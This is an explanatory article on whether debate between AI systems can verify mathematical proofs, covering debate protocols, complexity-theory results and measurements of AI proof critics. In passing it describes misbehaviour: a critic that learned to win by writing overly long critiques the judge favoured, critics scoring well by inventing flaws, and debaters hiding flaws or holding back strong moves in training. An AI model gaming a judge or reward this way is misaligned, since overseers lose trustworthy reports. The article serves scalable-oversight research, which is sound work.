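# Can debate between AI systems settle whether a mathematical proof is correct?

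## What a debate about a proof is meant to decide

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge weaker than either of them decides who wins. The judge may be a person or a model standing in for a person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI.

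Mathematical proofs are a hard test for debate. Each step in a proof has to follow from earlier ones, and one false step invalidates the proof. AI systems also write proofs faster than people can read them. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt looks back on the first round of First Proof, a trial of AI models on research problems. Together the models solved perhaps eight problems, but they also produced thousands of pages of worthless argument. Some of the worst mistakes were deep inside tedious calculations, where readers easily miss them.

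### The game

The prover defends a proof or a claim, and the critic attacks it. In the 2018 rules, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever helps one debater hurts the other equally. Developers train the debaters by self-play, with a model competing against copies of itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

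Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches or weather, and a debater who drops one argument for another loses. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and replies, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both sides play well, that path leads to the weakest place in the loser's case, and the judge can treat the path as evidence about the whole tree.

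Debate depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer might vary between settings. In their first, very small test, an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them.

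Results are less clear-cut when the debate is in ordinary language. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Hearing a single expert argue one side did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be chance. Human judges who are still wrong about four times in ten could not certify a proof. But the judges in this study had to weigh rival accounts of unfamiliar facts, and a dispute about a proof can be decided on a much more certain basis.

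### From a whole proof to one line

Suppose the prover offers this proof that 2 = 1.

1. Let a and b be equal and not zero: a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor both sides: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Replace a with b, which equals it: 2b = b.
7. Divide both sides by b: 2 = 1.

The critic challenges line 5. The prover answers that anyone may divide both sides of an equation by the same quantity. The critic replies that this fails when the quantity is zero, and that a − b is zero because line 1 makes a equal to b. The judge can now check the step without algebra by substituting 1 for both a and b. Line 4 becomes 2 × 0 = 1 × 0, which is true, and line 5 becomes 2 = 1, which is false. So line 5 does not follow from line 4, and the critic wins.

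The critic had to choose carefully which line to attack. Line 7 is false, like line 5, but it follows from line 6 because b is not zero. A critic who attacked line 7 because 2 isn't 1 would be right that the conclusion is false but lose the dispute over whether the step is valid.

Irving and colleagues imagined the same thing at full scale, with a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One debater claims that Lemma 23.8, on page 1729, is the first mistake. The other answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem by a certain definition, and they go on until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may not know the terms in that inference but may still be able to check it. Suppose both sides agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Someone who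 has never heard of functors can still see that the free functor must be unique too. Because the critic has committed to where the *first* mistake is, it cannot keep rejecting earlier lines of the proof.

They expected this picture to make readers uneasy, and it should, because a debater might make a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, and the opponent might miss it.

### Validity, truth and what a model knows

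The ruling on line 5 settles whether this written proof is valid, meaning that every step follows from what came before. It doesn't settle whether the theorem is true, because an invalid proof can reach a true conclusion. Striking out the sixes in 16/64, for example, gives the right answer, 1/4, by a nonsensical method. A more serious example is the four colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found an error. The theorem is still true, and the first correct proof came in 1976. A good critic debating Kempe's proof in 1885 should have won, but anyone who took the verdict to be about the theorem would have wrongly concluded that it was false.

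A valid proof establishes its theorem, but a theorem may still be true if a proof of it is flawed. The prover can therefore replace a flawed proof with a better one if the debate is about the theorem, but not if it is about the proof itself.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a more ambitious aim, which is to learn anything that a model knows. If a model can efficiently find the right answer to a problem, the debate should favour that answer while requiring only a manageable number of human judgements. They care about this because a model might recommend a plan while foreseeing consequences that its supervisors would hate, and the supervisors need to hear about them. But it is possible to know something without having a proof of it. For example, long experience can give an expert good reason to be 90% confident of a claim without any argument that a layperson could verify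 line by line. Debate might catch every false step in every written proof and still fail to draw out this kind of knowledge, because the model didn't reach it by steps.

An experiment can seem to address one of these questions when its evidence bears on another. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a critic attacking each solution and a weaker Gemini model as judge. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic, and 77.3% with training on the known correct answers. The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one. These results are encouraging, but the judge ruled on the final answer and was not instructed to grade the reasoning, so a solution that reached the right answer by striking out the sixes would have counted as a success.

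In early runs from the same work, critiques had no word limit. The critic learned to write at length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques.

### Completeness, soundness and the PSPACE result

Theorists want a debate to provide two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim wins, whatever the critic does. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim loses to an honest critic, whatever the prover does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines both in terms of probabilities. The judge must accept a true claim with probability at least c, which is above one half, and a false claim with probability at most s, which is below one half. Both guarantees must hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. If nothing in the debate is random, c is 1 and s is 0. Otherwise,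 repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s.

The "claim" in these definitions could be that a proof is valid or that a theorem is true. Soundness protects the judge from false steps if the claim is that the proof is valid, but it may not if the claim is that the theorem is true, as Kempe's case shows.

The guarantees also assume an honest debater, which training has to produce. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list what a developer would need to rely on debate training for honesty. The debaters must not hold back strong moves during training, human judgements must be good enough, and the rules must defeat obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

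As for how hard a question debate can settle in principle, Irving and colleagues took their answer from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems demand. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With no debate at all, H can settle the problems in the class P. Allow the prover one statement x, and H can settle the larger class NP, where the answer to a question q is yes if some x makes H(q, x) accept. This is the position of someone checking a written solution. Allow the critic a reply y, and the answer is yes if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. Let the number of turns grow polynomially too, and the condition for "yes" becomes

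∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

Problems of this form make up PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. So with optimal play on both sides, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which researchers believe is far larger than NP.

Their example of counting primes shows where debate gets its power. In a smaller version, the prover claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The critic asks for the count in each half. To reach seven, the prover has to lie about at least one half, and it claims four for 1–8, which is correct, and three for 9–16, where there are two. The critic picks 9–16. The prover claims one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and the critic picks 13–16. The prover then claims one each in 13–14 and 15–16, and the critic picks 15–16. Now the prover has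 to name a prime, and says 15. The judge, who has only had to check some additions, sees that 15 is 3 × 5. Narrowing sixteen numbers to one took four halvings, and narrowing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers to one would take a thousand.

To know which half was false, the critic had to know how many primes each half contains. Counting the primes up to 16 is easy, but counting those up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take something like 2⁵⁰⁰ operations with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they offered the result only as an analogy. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate starts from the same objection, that an honest debater might need exponentially many steps.

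In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) reduced the judge's work further, proving that for essentially the same class of problems the judge needs to read only about log n bits, where n is the length of the input. In one of their constructions, the prover writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit and the critic names one gate. The judge reads the gate's number and three more bits, or 23 bits in all for a circuit of a million gates. The result still assumes all-powerful debaters. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if a debater has limited resources, we can essentially trust only what it can verify with them.

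### What the judge has to be able to check

For debate to work, the question must break into parts that the judge can check in a reasonable time. One objection is that research mathematics will rarely meet this requirement. A modern theorem may rest on decades of definitions, and a claim may have several necessary conditions, each of which seems to need its own defence.

The objection does not account for the fact that the judge sees only one path through the tree of claims. Each split leaves a single part in dispute and drops the rest, so a tree with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ endpoints can have paths only a thousand splits long. If a claim needs both A and B, the critic must attack whichever looks weaker and cannot return to the other after losing. The judge never learns why the other part holds. The only evidence for it is that a capable critic with a strong incentive to win chose to attack elsewhere. That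 is good evidence if the critic could have found a flaw in that part, and almost no evidence otherwise.

The judge also does not have to understand every concept, as the functor example showed, but there must be some minimum competence below which debate would not help.

The judge's impatience is a harder problem to solve. If a false step fits what the judge already believes and takes forty exchanges to refute, a judge who rules after three will reward it, and training will then teach the prover to make more false claims like it. The usual answer is that a critic only has to show that a claim is wrong, without offering an alternative. In mathematics that can take very little work, as it did when setting both letters to 1 refuted line 5. That answer is less convincing for a step that depends on a deep lemma, where the critic may not be able to find a small counterexample.

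So the whole argument can be enormous, as long as the judge can follow one path to its end and decide whether the claim there is correct. The critic has to know which path to take. In the proof that 2 = 1, the critic had seven lines to search.

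## Debating a proof that is written out in full

A critic can read all seven lines before choosing one to attack. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same procedure to arguments of any length. It is "doubly" efficient because the judge does very little work and an honest debater does not much more than it would need to solve the problem alone. The 2018 theory limited only the judge's work.

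The motivating example was a legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. Every step of a long proof has to be right too, but a developer can't pay an expert to read a whole contract or proof just to produce one training label for a model.

### Three moves

The simplest version of the protocol goes like this.

1. The prover writes out the whole argument, step by step.
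2. The critic names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier lines on which that step relies.
3. The judge reads the step and those lines. If the step follows from them, the prover wins. Otherwise the critic wins.

A prover with a valid proof can't lose if the judge is competent, because whichever step the critic names will pass. An invalid proof has at least one step that doesn't follow from the lines it relies on, and an honest critic can find it by checking the steps one at a time. The critic can name any step that fails, not just the first mistake as in the 2018 sketch, because the judge takes the earlier lines as given. The critic must also be allowed to object that the last line isn't the theorem in question, in case the prover has correctly proved a different one.

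The prover must not be able to change its argument after learning which step the critic has chosen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with cross-examination, in which the judge can question a separate copy of a debater. With a language model, that means asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its context. Cross-examination also lets the judge read selected parts of the text and skip the rest. If the full proof is already written out and nobody can edit it, the judge needs cross-examination only for this second purpose.

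For a computation of T steps, each debater needs time of order T log T. The judge has to answer at most one question that calls for human judgement, and needs time of order l log T, where l is the length of such a question. The factor log T appears because writing down a position in a list of T steps takes about log T bits.

A proof fits the protocol slightly differently from a computation, because no program determines what the prover should write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover this case with a "witness", a solution that the prover must find and that a known procedure can check. Here the witness is the proof, and T is the number of steps needed to check it. The theorem takes the witness as given, so its step counts don't include the years or the computing power that went into finding the proof.

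### An example with 10,000 steps

Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and only step 6,214 is false. Each step is 30 words long and relies on two earlier lines, and a careful reader needs a minute to check it.

If a prover writes a 300,000-word proof, the critic may have to read all of it, which would take a person 167 hours, or about four working weeks. If the critic then reports that line 6,214 doesn't follow from lines 212 and 5,870, the judge needs to read only those three lines and can rule in a minute.

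| | 10,000 steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prover writes | 300,000 words | 300 million words |
| Critic reads | up to 300,000 words | up to 300 million words |
| Judge reads | 90 words and a 14-bit step number | 90 words and a 24-bit step number |

When the proof becomes a thousand times longer, the judge has ten more bits to read.

Without a critic, the judge would have to do the four weeks of reading. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for methods that need only a single prover, and explain why none can work for every problem. If the result depends on every one of the judge's answers being right, a judge who faces a prover alone has to check them all. Well-known methods for checking a single prover's work, including one in which the checker reads only three bits of a specially encoded solution, apply only to problems with an exact mathematical definition.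 Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the general theorems behind these methods are false when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement of whether a step is sound.

### Judges who give different answers

People may disagree about the same step, and one person may answer differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to judges whose answers are partly random. For each step, the prover now states how likely a human is to say yes.

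One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The prover leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates a probability of 3/4 that a human would agree about the flaw. If the critic objects, human raters decide whether they agree. The prover wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

If the critic doesn't object, the debate has to continue from one answer or the other. The prover and the critic each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of their sum determines the answer, so that "yes" comes up with the probability the prover stated. Neither side can bias the outcome as long as the other chooses at random.

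Small errors can add up. An error of 1/T in each of T probabilities can completely change the final result. The theorem therefore requires that, for some number K, changing each probability in the computation by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. Under this condition, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, using on the order of K² human answers. This is less work than checking everything only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

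Even in the best cases, "a constant number of queries" can be a very large number. The published protocol calls for 192 × d² × ln 100 human answers, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that is about 20 million answers about a single disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that version has different constants.

For an ordinary proof, K is large. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, all of them necessary, and the judge's chance of approving each one drops from 100% to 99.99%. The chance of approving all of them then drops from 100% to 37%. This makes K about 10,000 and K² about 100 million, far more than the number of steps in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't reduce the judge's work here, and the judge would do better to read the proof.

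A simpler remedy is to keep the three-move protocol and send the one disputed step to several judges. If each is right nine times in ten and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine judges will be wrong less than once in a thousand. But a dishonest critic can search 10,000 valid steps for one that most people misjudge, and adding judges then makes the wrong verdict more likely. So the judges have to be reliable on even the most confusing step in the proof, not just on average. In slides presenting the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions that human judges systematically get wrong as a problem for future research.

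### How many bits the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, replaces these rough orders of growth with an exact count. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be certain of the right answer, provided one debater plays perfectly. The count includes bits of the original input and of the debate, but not bits the judge skips, so the debate can be as long as the debaters like.

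In the construction with the logic circuit, each gate turns two bits into one, and the critic names one gate. For a circuit with s gates, the judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

If the circuit has 2²⁰ gates (about a million), the judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the gate's number, one for the output the prover wrote, and two for the gate's inputs. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0 and the output is 1. The judge knows from the circuit diagram that this is an AND gate, whose output should be 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the prover's entry is false and the critic wins. Doubling the number of gates would add one bit.

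The debaters could instead start at the circuit's final output and take turns choosing which input to follow back, until they reach a bit of the original question. This resembles the 2018 game, in which a debate follows one path through a tree. The judge has to read every choice along the path, so the number of bits it reads is the circuit's depth plus one. That works well for shallow circuits, but if a circuit has 2⁴⁰ gates and a depth of 2²⁰, the judge would read over a million bits, compared with 43 if the prover writes everything out. A long chain of reasoning is also deep, so the judge reads far less when the proof is written out.

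No protocol can do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ places. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach all of them, and so must read at least log n bits. Letting the judge make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

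The paper's central theorem is that a judge can settle a problem by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, exactly when the problem belongs to the class PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the computer a fixed helper text of polynomial length for each input length.

The first half of the proof shows that every problem in the class needs only O(log n) bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a debate of the 2018 kind, whose judge would normally have to work through the whole transcript. The prover writes out the judge's own calculation, gate by gate, and the critic names one gate for the judge to check. The second half proves the converse. A judge who reads so few bits can reach only a polynomial number of places in the transcript, so the debaters can leave out everything else. A table of polynomial size can then record what the judge would do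 in every case, and this table serves as the helper text.

Twenty bits may not settle every question with a million-bit input, for several reasons. One is the fixed multiple. For an input of 2²⁰ bits, the construction needs 43 bits if the judge's calculation takes n² gates and 63 if it takes n³, though both numbers are still tiny.

A more serious reason is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, as in the 2018 theorem. This matters little for the circuit with a million gates, which any computer can evaluate instantly, but it matters a great deal for the hardest problems in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with limited computing power could achieve such small counts.

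The construction also requires a circuit diagram of the judge, and nobody has one for a mathematician. Even a language model judge would be too opaque for the debaters to use this way, which the paper also lists as an open problem. The modest result about circuits, in which the prover fills in every entry and the critic identifies a bad one, carries over most directly to a written-out proof.

### Two servers that disagree

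Before anyone proposed AI debate, computer scientists had used rivals to help a weak referee check a long calculation without redoing it. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client with a weak computer who gives a demanding program to several servers. The client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which. Their prototype, Quin, worked on ordinary Windows programs.

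van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *VerSum*, a later system of the same kind, describe how Quin settles a dispute. Two servers run the same program on the same input and report different results. Their records match at the start and differ at the end, so there must be a step before which they agree and after which they don't. The client asks both servers for the state of the machine halfway through. If the states match, the client asks again at the three-quarter mark, and if they differ, at the one-quarter mark.

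Suppose the program has 10,000 steps and one server makes an error at step 6,214. The servers agree at step 5,000, disagree at 7,500, disagree at 6,250 and agree at 5,625. After at most 14 comparisons, the client finds the first step where they disagree. It can then run that step itself to see which server is right.

The servers send a hash of the machine's state, because the full state could fill gigabytes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed so that nobody can feasibly find two states with the same one. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes how much work is required in a version of this protocol used with blockchains. The referee's work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps and the logarithm of the memory used. Each server's work grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, because a server has to run the program to have a record.

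This kind of search only works if the program determines every step exactly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training neural networks, where this condition can fail. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Two honest servers can therefore produce different records without either making a mistake. Arun and colleagues had to write a software library that makes every chip use the same order. The library added about 60% to the running time of a Llama model with a billion parameters.

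### Why halving doesn't help the critic of a proof

Fourteen questions can find one bad step among 10,000 when there are two records to compare. A critic can't find a false step in a proof with so few questions, because it has no record of its own to compare with the prover's.

Earlier lines of a proof don't determine the next line in the way that a program determines a machine's next state, so two correct proofs of the same theorem may differ from the second line onwards. Even if the critic had its own proof, the first difference between the two wouldn't show the judge whether either was wrong, just as two honest servers can get different results by rounding in different orders. If the theorem is false, the critic can't have a valid proof of it to compare.

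If line 5,000 is false and the proof began from true statements, there must be a false step somewhere before it. The critic might therefore try to find out whether the line is true, but that may be as hard as proving the theorem. The critic in the prime-counting game had the same difficulty.

A true line in a proof does not show that the lines before it are sound. Someone who has wrongly derived 2 = 1 can multiply both sides by zero and get the true equation 0 = 0. A critic that found 0 = 0 at the midpoint and then searched only the second half would miss the error.

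A comparison would work if the prover and the critic each kept a record of *checking* the proof, noting after every step whether all the steps so far had passed. A dishonest prover would record no failures, while the critic would record one from step 6,214 onwards. The judge could then find the first difference with 14 questions. But the critic would have to check the first 6,214 steps to make its record, and it could then simply give the judge the number of the faulty step. Halving locates a disagreement between two parties who have already checked the proof, but it doesn't reduce the checking they have to do.

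The same is true of a halving protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper. The prover states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through a computation, the critic says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. The critic knows which half to choose because it runs the program itself. This version doesn't need cross-examination, but the judge has to read the memory at about log T points, so it is less attractive than having the critic name a step directly.

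### What the critic still has to do

If the whole proof is written out in full, the amount the judge has to read is no longer a serious obstacle. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power, because an honest critic that checks every step will find a false one, however much effort went into disguising it.

This kind of debate requires someone to write out every step of the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their results only for arguments that a person could, in principle, have verified by reading them from beginning to end. They leave open what to do when a powerful system reaches an answer by a computation that has no readable record of manageable length. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, therefore describe doubly-efficient debate as a solution for a more limited class of problems than the original proposal.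 When a proof is too long to write out, the debaters have to argue about summaries of its parts, and the critic can no longer find the error just by reading through the steps.

The theorem also assumes a very capable critic. In the mathematical model, the honest critic can find out how the judge would rule on any step, so it can find the error by checking enough steps. A real AI system has to predict those rulings from what it has learned, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very accurate predictions may overestimate what AI systems can do. Chen and colleagues object more broadly that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and that developers may have neither an equal pair nor a truthful model.

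During training, a person rules on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without a human judge once the model is in use, and trusting the prover's answer unless the critic points out a flaw. If the critic judges 9,999 steps correctly but misses the error in step 6,214, it will raise no objection, and the user will receive an invalid proof as valid.

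## How well AI critics find the false step

A model that writes good proofs may still be poor at checking them. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, but graded olympiad proofs correctly only half the time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a sign that checking lags behind proving.

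A critic can miss a false step or object to a valid one. Missing a false step does more harm in the three-move protocol, but a critic that objects to everything is also useless, so a good study has to measure both mistakes.

### How DeepSeek trained a critic

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without a proof checker such as Lean. They observe that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws, so they trained a critic first and used it to train a prover.

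1. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had an earlier model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof 0.
2. They trained the critic (their "verifier") to list a proof's flaws and then give it a score. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the critic's score and s is the expert's.
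3. They trained a second model, the "meta-verifier", to judge whether the flaws on the critic's list are real and justify its score. From then on they multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.
4. They trained the prover, using the critic's score as its reward. The prover also had to assess its own proof honestly, which counted for 24% of the reward.
5. They used the prover's new and harder proofs to train the critic further, and repeated the cycle.

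The second model, the meta-verifier, keeps the critic from being rewarded for invented flaws. Suppose that a proof fails at line 40 and the expert gives it 0. The critic also gives it 0, but places the error in line 12, which is correct. Under the rule in step 2, the critic still gets the full reward, 1 − |0 − 0| = 1. A critic could therefore score well by learning what bad proofs tend to look like, without finding their actual errors. If the meta-verifier grades the invented flaw at 0, the reward becomes 1 × 0 = 0.

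With this change, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier provided both the quality grades and the training reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, whether or not they are better.

A debate closes the same loophole, because a critic that wrongly blames line 12 loses when the judge reads that line. Li and colleagues call DeepSeek's method "debate-like" for this reason. Both methods assume that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. But the meta-verifier only checks flaws that the critic reports, so it does nothing about the ones the critic misses.

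To grade a new proof without an expert, Shao and colleagues ran the critic on it many times. The meta-verifier then checked several times each analysis that reported a flaw, and the majority of those checks decided whether the analysis was valid. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof got a 1. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely, and its grades agreed well with experts' grades in quality checks.

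They used the critic in a similar way to search for proofs of the hardest problems. The model kept a pool of candidate proofs, ran 64 checks on each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64. Mathematicians then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks. This is good evidence that the critic works on contest problems, whose solutions are short and use well-known techniques.

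One of their observations supports having a separate critic. When they asked an early version of the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic could easily find flaws.

### Measuring critics against experts

To measure a critic, researchers need proofs with known flaws, but the experts who identify those flaws don't always agree. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) quotes a figure of about 90.4% agreement between graders in contests with pass/fail marking. Graders sometimes disagree because they apply different standards. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of model graders on university-level proofs, uses two marking schemes, one for a student on a course and one that lets an author skip whatever a specialist would find trivial. A missing line that counts as a gap under the first scheme can be acceptable under the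 second.

AI models grade proofs much more accurately when they have a reference solution and a marking scheme. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports tests on contest proofs written by two small models and marked out of 7. With both aids, OpenAI's o3 was off by 0.49 points on average. Without them, o3 was off by 1.76 and DeepSeek-R1 by 3.65. The proofs earned few marks, averaging 0.92 for one model and 0.78 for the other, so giving every proof zero would have been off by only about 0.85. Newer models are stronger, but a critic checking a proof of a new theorem still has no reference solution.

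In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested critics without reference solutions. Their system, OSVerify, resembles the first half of a debate. One model looks for flaws in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter. A second model, which also sees the full proof, judges each proposed flaw separately 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious. OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of the 16 verdicts on any single flaw are "serious".

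OSVerify's threshold was set so that it would reject no more than 5% of valid proofs, and the test measured how many invalid proofs it rejected. The comparison method asks a model for 16 verdicts on the whole proof and counts the votes.

| Invalid proofs rejected | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify (contest problems) | First Proof (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
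| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second model | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Nie and colleagues used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a critic facing problems it could not solve. They also chose each threshold on the same proofs they used to measure performance, which slightly inflates the results. The research set has only 59 invalid and 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit meant that at most one valid proof could be wrongly rejected.

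They also measured how well the same model separates good from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 on whole research proofs and 0.90 on single proposed flaws, where it only had to say whether the flaw was serious. This bears directly on debate because, at least for this model, ruling on a named flaw is much easier than judging a proof.

A proof that an AI critic accepts may still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose a model produces 2,000 research proofs and only 100 are valid. A critic that rejects 58% of invalid proofs and 5% of valid ones will pass 95 valid proofs and 798 invalid ones. The share of valid proofs rises from one in twenty to about one in nine, which is still far too low to trust a proof because it passed.

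### Finding the place

A critic in a debate has to name the faulty step as well as reject the proof. Barkallah and colleagues tested this with two methods. In the simpler method, a model reads the whole proof and lists its errors. In the other, the model first rewrites the proof as separate blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then checks every block.

One solution to a 2024 IMO problem shows why blocks help. An early result established that a certain set never contains both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. In a long proof the two statements may be pages apart, but the rewritten version puts them next to each other.

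On Hard2Verify, a collection of 200 AI-written contest solutions in which experts labeled every step, both methods found around 90% of the false steps after eight passes with GPT-5.4 mini. They did much worse on research papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged, and both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors after eight passes. The methods also flagged several other places per paper, some of which may be real mistakes that the authors never mentioned.

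A stricter critic misses fewer errors but raises more objections, some of them wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a system that checked 21 research-level proofs step by step. The system caught all ten invalid proofs but wrongly rejected three of the eleven valid ones.

### What more passes can and cannot do

If a critic misses an error with probability m on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance that all k passes miss it is m^k. With m = 0.4, eight passes reduce that chance to less than one in a thousand. But if every pass misses the same errors, the chance stays at 0.4.

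The last column below assumes that the critic can never detect 30% of errors and misses each of the others one time in seven, so a single pass also misses 40% of errors.

| Passes | Independent | Same blind spot | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 40% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 40% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 40% | 30.0% |

Running the same model again gives it another chance to find a given error, but m, the chance of missing it, varies from error to error. A few passes are enough when m is 0.2, but no number of passes will find the error when m is 1. An average miss rate of 40% doesn't show whether more passes would help.

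Real critics' results are closer to the last two columns than to the first. Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One pass of the plain method missed 46% of them. If a second pass had missed errors independently of the first, the two together would have missed only 21%, but extra passes made almost no difference. The block method missed 34% in one pass and 29% after several, an improvement of about one error. Nie and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of voting levelled off as they added votes.

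More passes also produce more false alarms. If a critic has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a valid proof on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34% after eight passes and 96% after 64. Running a critic many times therefore requires a reliable way to dismiss bad objections, which is the role of DeepSeek's meta-verifier and of the judge in a debate.

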